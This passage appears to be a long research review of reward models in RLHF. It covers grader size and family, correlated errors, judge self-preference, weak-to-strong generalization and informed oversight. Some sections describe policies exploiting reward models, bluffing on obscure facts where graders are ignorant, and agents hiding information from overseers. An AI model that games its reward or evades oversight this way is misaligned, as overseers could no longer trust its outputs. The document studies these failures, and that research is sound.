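When trained on both sets of comparisons together, the Qwen-based reward model did as well as the Llama-based ones despite its different pretraining. It scored three to six points lower than they did when trained on the Tulu comparisons alone. The choice of comparisons made a larger difference. A reward model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 74.3% when trained on the Tulu comparisons and 62.9% when trained on Skywork's, although it started with the same knowledge in both cases.

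In the last column, factuality rises with each stage of Tulu 3's training, and Malik and colleagues suggest that abilities gained in later training carry over to the reward model. However, the order is reversed in the first column. With 475 questions, random error alone is about two points, so these differences between stages may be due to chance.

The evidence of inheritance is clearer in mathematics. When trained on both sets of comparisons, the reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct got 71.6% of the mathematics questions right, while those built on the 8B Tulu 3 and Llama models got between 57.9% and 62.8%. It also beat reward models built on 70-billion-parameter Llama and Tulu 3 checkpoints. Qwen's chat models are also strong at mathematics, and such a broad ability may carry over more visibly than any particular set of facts.

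Value differences between families can persist across model sizes. Christian and colleagues compared Llama and Gemma chat models in 21 pairings, with sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. In every pairing, Llama favored "freedom" over "love" relative to Gemma, and the contrast generally grew with model size.

They also varied the amount of training data, using 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from one dataset and 77,000 from another. The number of comparisons mattered more than their source. A Qwen-based reward model didn't converge with the others at all during training on the 77,000, and may have moved further from them. Reward models from the GRM series still showed a large gap between Llama and Gemma after more than 630,000 comparisons. The training method for that series is designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, and it may also preserve the original model's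 biases.

The figure of roughly 100,000 comparisons for bringing Llama- and Gemma-based reward models together is specific to one pair of models, one kind of value and one training method. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training all the weights might remove inherited leanings faster. Razin and colleagues found that Gemma- and Llama-based reward models from the GRM series improved Llama policies by similar amounts on average, but Christian and colleagues' results show that reward models from this series differ clearly in what they value.

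### Where developers start their reward models

Developers still usually start the reward model from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Malik and colleagues call this standard for a project's first reward model, and note that some developers later retrain it from improved versions of the policy. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also describes the SFT model as the typical starting point. According to *SteerRM* (2026), the Tulu 3 8B reward model was initialized from the Tulu 3 8B SFT checkpoint.

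Researchers mostly cite performance when they explain their choice of reward model. According to *SteerRM*, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct benefits from that model's training in following instructions. Malik and colleagues found that every chat or fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B they tried made a better reward model than the pretrained version. The pretrained version averaged 64.9 on their benchmark, while the others averaged at least 68.2. They base their case for matching the reward model to the policy on the PPO results, not on what either model knows. They advise developers to apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own checkpoint instead of using the published reward model directly.

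Developers don't always start the reward model and the policy from the same checkpoint. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists a single 8B reward model alongside its finished 8B, 70B and 405B models. The larger two were built on separately pretrained versions of Llama 3.1, so they belong to the same family as the reward model but come from different pretrained weights. The final training stage for these models used problems with checkable answers, so the listing doesn't mean the 8B reward model judged the 405B model's claims.

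## Must the reward model be as large as the policy?

A reward model can be much smaller than the policy for most of what developers want from it. This is less clear for factual accuracy, because larger models in a family usually know more facts. On TriviaQA, for example, Llama 2 7B missed at least a fifth of the questions that Llama 2 70B got right. If missing knowledge leads a reward model to favor falsehoods, a 7B reward model should have trouble training a 70B policy, even one from the same family.

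### One small reward model for every policy

The best-known apparent counterexample is InstructGPT. OpenAI trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them. The largest policy had 29 times as many parameters as the reward model, yet labelers preferred its answers to those of the original 175B GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives practical reasons for this choice. A 175B reward model might have predicted human choices better, but its training was less stable. OpenAI also started PPO's value function, a network that predicts the score an answer will get, from a copy of the reward model. Running two extra 175B networks would have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, 6B reward models "led to equally strong PPO models".

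The choice of initial model for the reward model didn't seem to matter much either. The final version started from a 6B GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public datasets, mostly for question answering, but starting from plain GPT-3 or the supervised fine-tuned model gave similar results.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a post from January 2022, gives two measures of truthfulness at each stage of training, combined across policy sizes:

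| Measure | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate on closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

The paper gives 21% instead of 17.2% for the final hallucination rate. Either way, the rate more than doubled during reinforcement learning, as we'd expect if the reward model knew too little. But in a closed-domain task, such as summarizing an article, the answer should use only information from the prompt, so the reward model doesn't need stored facts to catch an invented detail. A 6B model may do this less reliably than a 175B one, but the problem would then be poor reading comprehension. The labels may also have contributed, since OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness first, which could have favored fuller answers.

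TruthfulQA is more relevant because models answer its 817 questions from memory. Scores on it doubled during reinforcement learning with the small reward model. But many of the questions are about popular myths, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and a 6B model may well have learned the truth about those. Neither measure focuses on obscure facts that a 175B model has learned and a 6B model hasn't. Overall preference ratings would also be a weak test of such facts, because only about 12% of the reward model's training prompts were questions without a source text.

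### What over-optimization curves measure

If a large policy can exploit gaps in a small reward model's knowledge, the damage should grow as the policy gets larger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) briefly tested the effect of policy size in a study of over-optimization, where further training raises the reward model's score but makes the answers worse.

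Having people judge answers throughout training would have been expensive, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6B reward model instead. They called it the gold reward model and treated its preferences as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

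The gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. The gold score R fitted these curves:

- Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α mostly sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how soon it starts to fall. For best-of-N, the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to N of about 150. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

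Larger proxies had a lower β, so policies could improve further before the gold score fell. With reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size. There was weak evidence that a proxy's accuracy mattered more than its size, because proxies that predicted the gold model's choices equally well were about equally robust to optimization.

To test the effect of policy size, Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a proxy with 12 million. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less. But both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly equal for the two. So the 6B policy exploited the proxy no more than the 1.2B policy did, even though it was 500 times the proxy's size. The results were similar with a 3B proxy.

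This is evidence against the idea that larger policies are generally better at exploiting a small reward model, but we can learn little from it about factual errors, because the gold score is itself a model's preference. Suppose the gold model hasn't learned who makes the Volvo B58 and prefers "BMW" because that answer is better written. The proxies learn the same preference from its labels, and the policy learns to answer "BMW". Both scores rise, so the experiment records an improvement. If the gold model has learned a fact that a proxy hasn't, the proxy's mistake does lower the gold score, but we can't separate it from mistakes about style or relevance. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out errors in the labels themselves, such as when labelers choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

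Researchers still use this setup. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the gold score and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used an 8B gold model for its smaller policies but switched to GPT-4.1 Nano for policies of about 3B, because the gold model has to be more capable than the proxy. A more capable gold model should miss fewer factual errors, but its score still combines accuracy with every other quality it rewards.

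Newer results also complicate the finding on policy size. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies of 0.6B to 8B against one fixed reward model. Larger policies scored higher when the reward model gave only a verdict. When it reasoned first, the 8B policy reached the highest peak score but began to decline after about 130 training steps. The 4B policy peaked at around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the recorded run. Larger policies may find a reward model's weaknesses sooner. But this study compared policies by training step, while Gao and colleagues compared them at equal KL divergence, so the 8B policy may simply have changed more with each step.

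### Varying the size of the reward model

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. One set of runs used a 52B reward model for every policy, and the other used a reward model the same size as the policy.

To detect over-optimization, they split the human comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on the two halves. They trained a policy against a reward model from the first half and also scored its answers with one from the second. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second reward model gave lower scores. Larger reward models were more robust to over-optimization. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly under the 52B reward model, even though the small reward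 models were as large as the policies.

Matching the policy's size therefore didn't make a reward model good enough. A larger reward model was better even for a small policy with much less knowledge, which suggests that size helps in ways other than closing a knowledge gap. Llama 2's larger reward models also predicted annotators' choices more accurately. But Bai and colleagues never trained a policy against a reward model smaller than itself, so their experiments don't test InstructGPT's arrangement.

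They also found that size didn't stop a reward model from rewarding confident errors. On a separate set of test comparisons, the 52B model was confidently wrong about three pairs, each time preferring a polished but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the polished answer said the United States has 270 presidential electors and a candidate needs at least 250 to win (the correct numbers are 538 and 270). Bai and colleagues point out that people had written this answer, while the reward model had learned only from model-written ones. The labels may also have contributed. The researchers didn't expect the crowdworkers who supplied them to check many facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken links.

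More recent studies also find that larger reward models help, but more on some tasks than others. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 7B policy with reward models of 7B to 72B. The 72B reward model gave the best results on ArenaHard, a test of general chat quality, and about 3% higher accuracy than the 7B reward model on AIME25, a mathematics competition. On coding tests, the choice of reward model changed results by less than 1%. The policy trained with the 7B reward model raised its scores by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with the 72B one.

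*RANGER* (2026) trained an agent to retrieve information from graphs and used a language model to grade the relevance of what it found. With an 8B grader, the agent did worse than a baseline system. A 24B grader produced a much better agent, and a 128B grader added little more. The smallest grader also gave the highest scores, much like the judges that were too generous without a reference answer. *RANGER* suggests that smaller graders make more scoring errors, which the agent may learn to exploit. But the grader sees the retrieved material, so it mostly judges relevance rather than recalling facts.

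The best grader can also depend on the policy's size. *RLSR* (2025) computed rewards with either a light or a heavy embedding model, which turns text into numbers that represent its meaning. On two tests of open-ended writing, a 32B policy gained more from the heavy model, while smaller policies did better with the light one. This suggests that a small policy may not benefit from finer distinctions in the reward.

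### Strong models trained on weak labels

If a large policy did better than the small reward model that trains it, that would be an example of weak-to-strong generalization. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of generalization at OpenAI with models of very different sizes from the GPT-4 family.

They first fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples. They fine-tuned a large model on those imperfect labels and a second copy of the large model on correct ones. The second copy represents what the large model can do with good supervision. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

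PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here, "student" is the accuracy of the large model trained on weak labels, "supervisor" is the small model's accuracy, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the large model trained on correct labels. If these are 70%, 60% and 80%, the PGR is 50%. A PGR of zero means the student was no more accurate than its supervisor.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | PGR with the best additional methods |
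|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | about 50% for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor | nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | from near 0% to above 40%, falling as the gap in size grew | higher, especially for large students |
| Predicting human preferences between ChatGPT answers | about 10%, almost never above 20% | 30–40% |

The best method for the language tasks added a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. For chess, the researchers trained a series of intermediate models, each on the previous one's labels.

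The preference task was reward modeling. To get the 30–40% result, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the answers, without telling it which ones people preferred. They also stopped training when accuracy on the correct labels was highest. A developer without correct labels couldn't choose the stopping point this way, and the researchers call it "cheating".

Students copied some of their supervisors' errors. When a student and its supervisor differed greatly in size, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose early in training and then fell before the first pass through the data was complete. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which gives some support to the idea that a knowledgeable policy could outperform an ignorant grader.

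However, Burns and colleagues studied fine-tuning on a fixed set of labels, some of them wrong, rather than reinforcement learning. In PPO, the policy produces new answers and shifts toward whichever ones score well, including false ones that the reward model favors. A policy may therefore pick up more of its grader's errors than a fine-tuned student does.

The poor result on preferences applies more directly to reward models. It shows that a large model trained on a weaker model's preference labels can end up only slightly more accurate than the weaker model, despite its much greater knowledge. Making the reward model as large as the policy may therefore help little if the labels come from a weaker source. In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, co-author Jan Leike called this some evidence that RLHF won't scale once models become smarter than the people who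 label their answers. He added that the comparison is only an analogy, because people differ from small models.

Later work has extended the finding that strong students outperform weak supervisors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) found the same effect in interactive tasks such as online shopping. A strong model trained on a weak model's recorded attempts recovered up to 39.4% of the performance of a model trained on expert examples. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models on preferences that differ from those used in training. As its title indicates, gains on the original preferences can fail to carry over.

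### When a smaller grader is enough

A small grader can be enough when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A model that couldn't write a good summary of a long report may detect a wrong date in one. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike describes the relative ease of checking as the common theme of methods that use AI to help people supervise AI.

A smaller reward model can also be enough when the policy already has the desired behavior and the reward only needs to select it. OpenAI described InstructGPT's training as a way to "unlock" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. To teach a 175B policy to follow instructions, the reward model has to recognize when an answer follows them, but it doesn't need all of the policy's knowledge.

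Neither advantage helps much with recalled facts. Recognizing a correct name is often easier than producing it, but only if the model has stored some information about it. If a 6B reward model has never learned who makes the Volvo B58, it can't check the answer "BMW", however simple that answer is. The policy's knowledge doesn't help either unless something in the reward favors using it.

But a reward model doesn't have to know every fact to discourage bluffing. In the earlier invented example, a hedge scored 0.3 and an ignorant reward model gave every confident statement 0.6. Suppose a smaller reward model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and scores those correctly, but still gives 0.6 to every confident statement on the rest. An answer with a 30% chance of being right is really worth −0.4, so its average score is

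k × (−0.4) + (1 − k) × 0.6 = 0.6 − k

Bluffing therefore scores less than a hedge once k is above 30%. When a known error is worth −1, bluffing averages 0.6 − 1.6k, and k has to exceed only about 19%.

| Share of answers the reward model knows | Average score for a 30% guess | Average score for a known error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| 100% | −0.40 | −1.00 |

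In this example, a reward model that knows half the answers is enough to make both guesses and known errors score below a hedge. This may partly explain why small reward models work as well as they do.

The calculation assumes that the policy can't distinguish the questions the reward model can answer from those it can't. In practice it may be able to, because small models mostly lack obscure facts and a policy can learn to behave differently on obscure subjects, as those trained by Kang and colleagues did. Suppose the reward model can answer 80% of questions about famous subjects and 10% of those about obscure ones. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then scores −0.2 on a famous subject and 0.5 on an obscure one. The policy learns to hedge on famous subjects and bluff on obscure ones, where users are also least likely to notice errors.

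## If the reward model shares the policy's knowledge, does it share its errors?

A reward model built from the policy's checkpoint starts with the policy's false beliefs as well as its true ones. Suppose a myth appeared so often in pretraining that the policy learned it as fact. The reward model starts with the same myth and may even score a correction lower than the myth itself. Shared knowledge helps the reward model catch errors that the policy has the knowledge to recognize, but it provides no independent basis for catching errors the policy learned as fact.

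### When an outside grader catches more

In a hypothetical example, a policy makes 100 false claims, of which 40 are known errors and 60 are sincere. One grader comes from the policy's own family and the other from a different one.

| Grader | Known errors flagged (of 40) | Sincere errors flagged (of 60) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Another family | 20 | 24 | 44 |

The outside grader catches more errors in total, but the same-family grader catches more of those the policy could have avoided. A low score on one of these known errors may teach the policy to use what it already knows on other questions too. If the error is sincere, the policy can learn to hedge or change its answer on that question, but this won't help much elsewhere because the policy can't tell which of its other beliefs are false.

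The totals also depend on the mix of errors. If a share s of the errors are known, the graders catch these shares overall:

- Same family: 0.75s + 0.10(1 − s)
- Another family: 0.50s + 0.40(1 − s)

The two graders catch the same number of errors when s, the share of errors that are known, is about 55%. If 80% were known, the same-family grader would catch 62 errors and the outside grader 48. If only 20% were known, the same-family grader would catch 23 and the outside grader 42.

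Nobody has measured this mix for a policy in training, and it would depend on how we test what the policy knows. The example also leaves out true claims that a grader wrongly flags. An outside grader might flag more of these because it won't recognize some facts that the policy knows.

### How much models' errors overlap

The outside grader is useful only if its false beliefs differ from the policy's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

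Models from the same company shared more errors, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A strong grader from another company may therefore share more errors with a strong policy than their separate origins suggest. Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, though, since two good models that gave the same correct answer would both be marked wrong.

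Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy, because two accurate models agree often simply by being right. They call it CAPA:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities each model assigns to the options. c_exp is the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. For two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions, c_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.65. If they agree 75% of the time, κ is about 0.28. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

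The researchers then had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without a reference answer. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after controlling for the answering model's accuracy. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model).

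Goel and colleagues also found evidence that a different model can supply knowledge that the one in training lacks. They trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, a method called weak-to-strong training, using 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The larger model gained more when the two models made different mistakes. Even after training on correct labels, the larger model got some test questions wrong that the smaller model got right. When trained on the smaller model's labels instead, it answered 42% of these correctly. The larger models learned from labels, and they might learn less from an outside reward model's scores.

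### Errors that a model repeats every time

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on sincere errors. It studied "self-consistent" errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer in its most likely response and in 15 further samples. As models grew larger, other errors became much rarer, but self-consistent ones stayed about as common or became slightly more common. If the same is true of policies in training, sincere errors may make up a growing share of the remaining errors, which would favor the outside grader.

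Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors made by Qwen 2.5 14B. This is compatible with the 60% overlap Kim and colleagues found, because they counted only questions that both models got wrong, and their models had to choose from a few options.

Tan and colleagues also tested how well probes detect these self-consistent errors. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random error as more suspect than a random correct answer, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes on the answering model's own activations scored between 0.75 and 0.86 when trained and tested on the same dataset. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored only 0.53 to 0.75. Some errors that look sincere from a model's output are therefore known errors according to the probe.

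They then gave Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to other models and trained probes on those models' activations. The table shows the results for self-consistent errors on science questions.

| Model the probe reads | Family | AUROC alone | AUROC combined with Qwen 7B's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | the answering model | 0.825 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | same | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | different | 0.813 | 0.845 |
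| Qwen 2.5 72B | same | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | different | 0.874 | 0.879 |

Model size mattered much more than family here. Moving from a 3B to a 70B model added about 0.06 to the score of the probe alone, while changing families added less than 0.01. A larger model from the policy's family can apparently recognize many of the smaller model's firm mistakes, presumably because it has learned the right answers. So the objection is strongest when the reward model and policy are copies of the same checkpoint, as in the Llama 2 argument, and weaker when a 70B model grades a 7B model from the same family. But these results come from one answering model and one dataset, and the differences between families are small enough to be noise.

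### Do graders favor their own family's writing?

A reward model could also miss an error because it favors the way its own model family writes. Malik and colleagues tested for this bias using eight models' answers to 977 prompts. They compared how different reward models ranked the same answers, so differences in answer quality couldn't explain the result. Reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen each ranked answers from their own base model or its close relatives slightly higher than the other reward models did. The effect was statistically significant and held whichever set of comparisons the reward models had learned from.

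Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had already found a similar bias in LLM judges in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B on news summaries. The judges tended to prefer their own summaries, and GPT-4 could pick out its own 73.5% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own writing better or worse, the preference changed roughly in proportion. They took this as evidence that recognition contributes to the preference, but note that the correlation doesn't prove it.

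Later studies disagree about the cause. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues had judges from four model families compare answers, with no model judging its own. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the others. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to that judge, and accounting for this removed 61% of the measured effect. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favored their own coding answers when all the answers compared were highly predictable to the judge. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant preference after controlling for quality and for how harsh each judge was, although labels naming the author did change the scores of identical answers.

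A reward model's general bias toward its model family's style may do little harm in training. In PPO and best-of-N, every answer comes from the policy, so a bonus that all answers receive equally cancels out. A bias toward predictable text is more worrying, because it would give the largest bonus to answers the policy was already likely to write. A reward model built on Gemma with this bias would tend to favor "BMW", Gemma's usual answer about the Volvo B58, even if its weights contained the correct answer.

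### Shared authorship or a shared mistake?

A judge that prefers its own answer may simply be right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with checkable answers to tell when such a preference is correct. On mathematics problems that either Qwen 2.5 72B or a rival model got right, but not both, Qwen was right about 97% of the time when it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred that answer 86% of the time, and 73% of the time on the factual questions in MMLU. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced these errors.

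In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added a control. On questions a judge had got wrong, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and asked it to judge again. The judge often voted for the replacement about as readily as for its own. This accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. Most of the apparent bias therefore comes from judges' difficulty evaluating any model's answers to questions they can't answer themselves.

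That finding weakens the case against same-family graders, but it doesn't show that they are safe. The replacement had to be wrong but could repeat the original error, and since models often make the same mistake, some replacements probably matched the judge's own error. The control can therefore show that authorship matters little, but it can't separate a judge that lacks the answer from one that is confident in a wrong answer. A same-family reward model would have trouble in both cases, while an outside one might correct only the second.

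### Checking answers within and across families

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared these arrangements directly. They had 37 models solve problems from nine benchmarks and judge whether solutions were correct. Each model checked its own solutions, those of other models in its family and those of other families. The researchers measured verifier gain:

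gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 54 of the correct answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 73% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 13 points. If the verifier accepts 32 of the wrong answers instead, the gain falls to about 3 points, even though the verifier accepts just as many correct answers.

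Gains from verification were largest when the verifier and solver came from different model families, smaller when they came from the same family, and smallest when a model checked its own solutions. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled those it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps because they had already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

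Lu and colleagues define "family" in a way that limits what their study can show about shared pretraining. They counted a pretrained model and its chat version as separate families. They also counted the DeepSeek-R1 models as their own family, although the versions in this size range are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further. Some of the "cross-family" verifiers therefore shared most of their stored facts with the model they checked, so part of their advantage must come from differences in later training or reasoning style.

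### Why a same-family grader can still help

The probe results from Gekhman and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to recognize an error that it couldn't avoid making. Training can strengthen this ability. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models became much more accurate at checking their own solutions after practicing verification, and that the skill carried over to another model's solutions. Lu and colleagues only prompted their verifiers, so a reward model trained to score answers could do better than their self-checking results suggest.

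But this advantage is smaller for facts than for reasoning. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped most in mathematics and in logic puzzles such as Sudoku, where a verifier can test a solution without knowing how to find it, and helped less on tests of factual knowledge. So a same-family reward model can still catch slips and guesses about facts, but it will probably approve most of the policy's firm false beliefs.

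### Combining graders from different families

A panel could include both kinds of grader. In the invented example, suppose an answer loses points if either grader flags it. If the graders' catches overlap as much as possible, the panel flags 30 known errors and 24 sincere ones, or 54 in total. If their catches are independent, it flags about 63. But if each grader wrongly flags 10% of true claims, the panel could wrongly flag up to 20%. Requiring both graders to agree would reduce false alarms, but the panel would then catch at most 26 errors.

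In practice, adding more judges brings less independence than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effectively independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the main dataset, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, two judges are equivalent to 1.4, and adding more similar judges could never raise the total above 2.6. The best single judge matched or beat the panel's majority vote on all three main datasets. On one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.2% and the panel scored 77.7%. These datasets tested inferences from short texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another, so judges' errors on recalled facts could be either more correlated or less.

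Majority voting is a poor way to use a grader with rare knowledge. If one grader in nine knows that a claim is false, the other eight outvote it. Letting a single objection lower the score would preserve that knowledge but cause more false alarms.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that combining several reward models reduced reward hacking. This worked better when the models were pretrained separately with different random seeds than when only their fine-tuning seeds differed, which supports the worry that models built from the same checkpoint share errors. But even separately pretrained reward models had some errors in common, and policies still exploited them.

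An outside grader also has a practical drawback. In PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, reward models from a different lineage trained the policy less well. Developers could keep a same-lineage reward model for overall quality and use the outside grader only to lower the scores of answers with factual claims it rejects. To limit false alarms, they could have it reject a claim only when it can give a different answer with high confidence. It would then reject "BMW" if it had learned that Volvo makes the B58, but not merely because it lacked information about the bus.

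## Will a reward model that has the knowledge use it?

A reward model that starts as a copy of the policy's checkpoint has the policy's stored facts, but those facts affect its scores only if it learns to use them during training. Alignment researchers were working on a more general form of this problem years before the Llama 2 paper, first under the name "informed oversight" and then as "eliciting latent knowledge".

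### Informed oversight

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the informed oversight problem in 2016 and restated it in 2019. In this problem, an overseer trains an agent by rewarding good actions. To reward the right ones, the overseer has to know whatever the agent knows about how good each action is.

One of his early examples was plagiarism. Suppose the overseer wants an AI to make original art but can't tell an original work from a copy of something it has never seen. Both earn the same reward, so the AI has no reason to avoid copying, even though it has the information to tell whether it copied. The 2019 version used an agent that defends a computer network. An overseer could watch every bit that crosses the network and still miss an attack, because traffic that does a lot of damage can look harmless to someone without the knowledge to interpret it.

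A wiki entry by jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, states the condition more formally. Let U(y) be the real value of an action y to the overseer and B(y) the reward the overseer gives. If B(y) is an "efficient estimate" of U(y) relative to the agent, then maximizing the reward is the same as maximizing the real value, as far as the agent can tell. An estimate is efficient relative to an agent if the agent can't predict which way it will be wrong:

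E[B(y) − U(y) | what the agent knows] = 0, for every action y

So the overseer is allowed to make mistakes, even large ones, as long as the agent can't predict them. The ignorant reward model in the earlier invented example fails this test. It scored a confident answer at 0.6, while the policy estimated the answer's value at −0.4, so the one-point overestimate was predictable from what the policy knew.

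Informed oversight only requires the reward model to catch errors that the policy can recognize, so some hallucinations can still pass. If both models have learned the same myth as fact, the policy can't predict any error in the score, and the condition is met even though the answer is false.

jessicat gives several examples in which an overseer smarter than the agent still fails to meet the condition. In one, the agent solves a Sudoku puzzle and outputs part of its solution. The overseer can find other solutions, but most of them don't match the agent's fragment, so it can't tell whether the fragment belongs to any valid solution. In another, the overseer wants cat pictures with no hidden messages. If it can't detect hidden messages, it has to give every picture the same score. A third uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If the agent picks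 a secret input and outputs the result, greater intelligence doesn't help the overseer work out the input.

In each case the agent has information because of how it arrived at its output. The overseer receives the output without that history.

### What the policy learns while answering

A reward model copied from the policy can also lack information that the policy uses in its answer. The copy contains what the policy had stored when developers made it, but the policy can pick up a lot more while writing an answer, by searching the web, running a calculation, or drafting several answers and discarding all but one.

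Suppose a policy with a search tool finds a page confirming that Volvo makes the B58, then adds a launch year that wasn't on the page. The policy had access to the page when it wrote the year, but a reward model given only the question and the answer can't detect that the page gave no date. Or suppose the policy drafts three answers, each naming a different manufacturer, and confidently states the third. The disagreement between drafts is good evidence that the policy is guessing, but a reward model given only the final text doesn't receive that evidence.

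A copy of the policy could in principle repeat the work, for instance by drafting its own answers and comparing them. A standard reward model instead scores each answer in a single pass, so it may miss even some facts it has stored, like those that the models tested by Calderon and colleagues recalled only after reasoning.

### Showing the overseer more

One remedy is to let the overseer see how the agent reached its decision. jessicat notes that this would give the overseer all of the agent's information and so make its estimate efficient. But the overseer must then understand the agent's internal workings, and jessicat would prefer a solution that assumes little about them.

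A copied reward model has an advantage over most overseers because its internal representations are similar to the policy's at the start of training. But it computes its own internal state from the finished answer and doesn't receive the policy's. Developers could also give it the policy's written reasoning, but if that reasoning affects the score, the policy can adjust it, as well as the answer, to score higher.

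Another remedy is to give a low score to anything the overseer can't verify. In a discussion that followed the 2019 version, Christiano objected that this wastes the agent's knowledge. Some actions work well for reasons that are hard to discover, and an agent penalized for them would have no incentive to use what it knows. The retrained reward model in the earlier example had the same flaw, because it trained the policy to hedge on answers that were 95% likely to be right.

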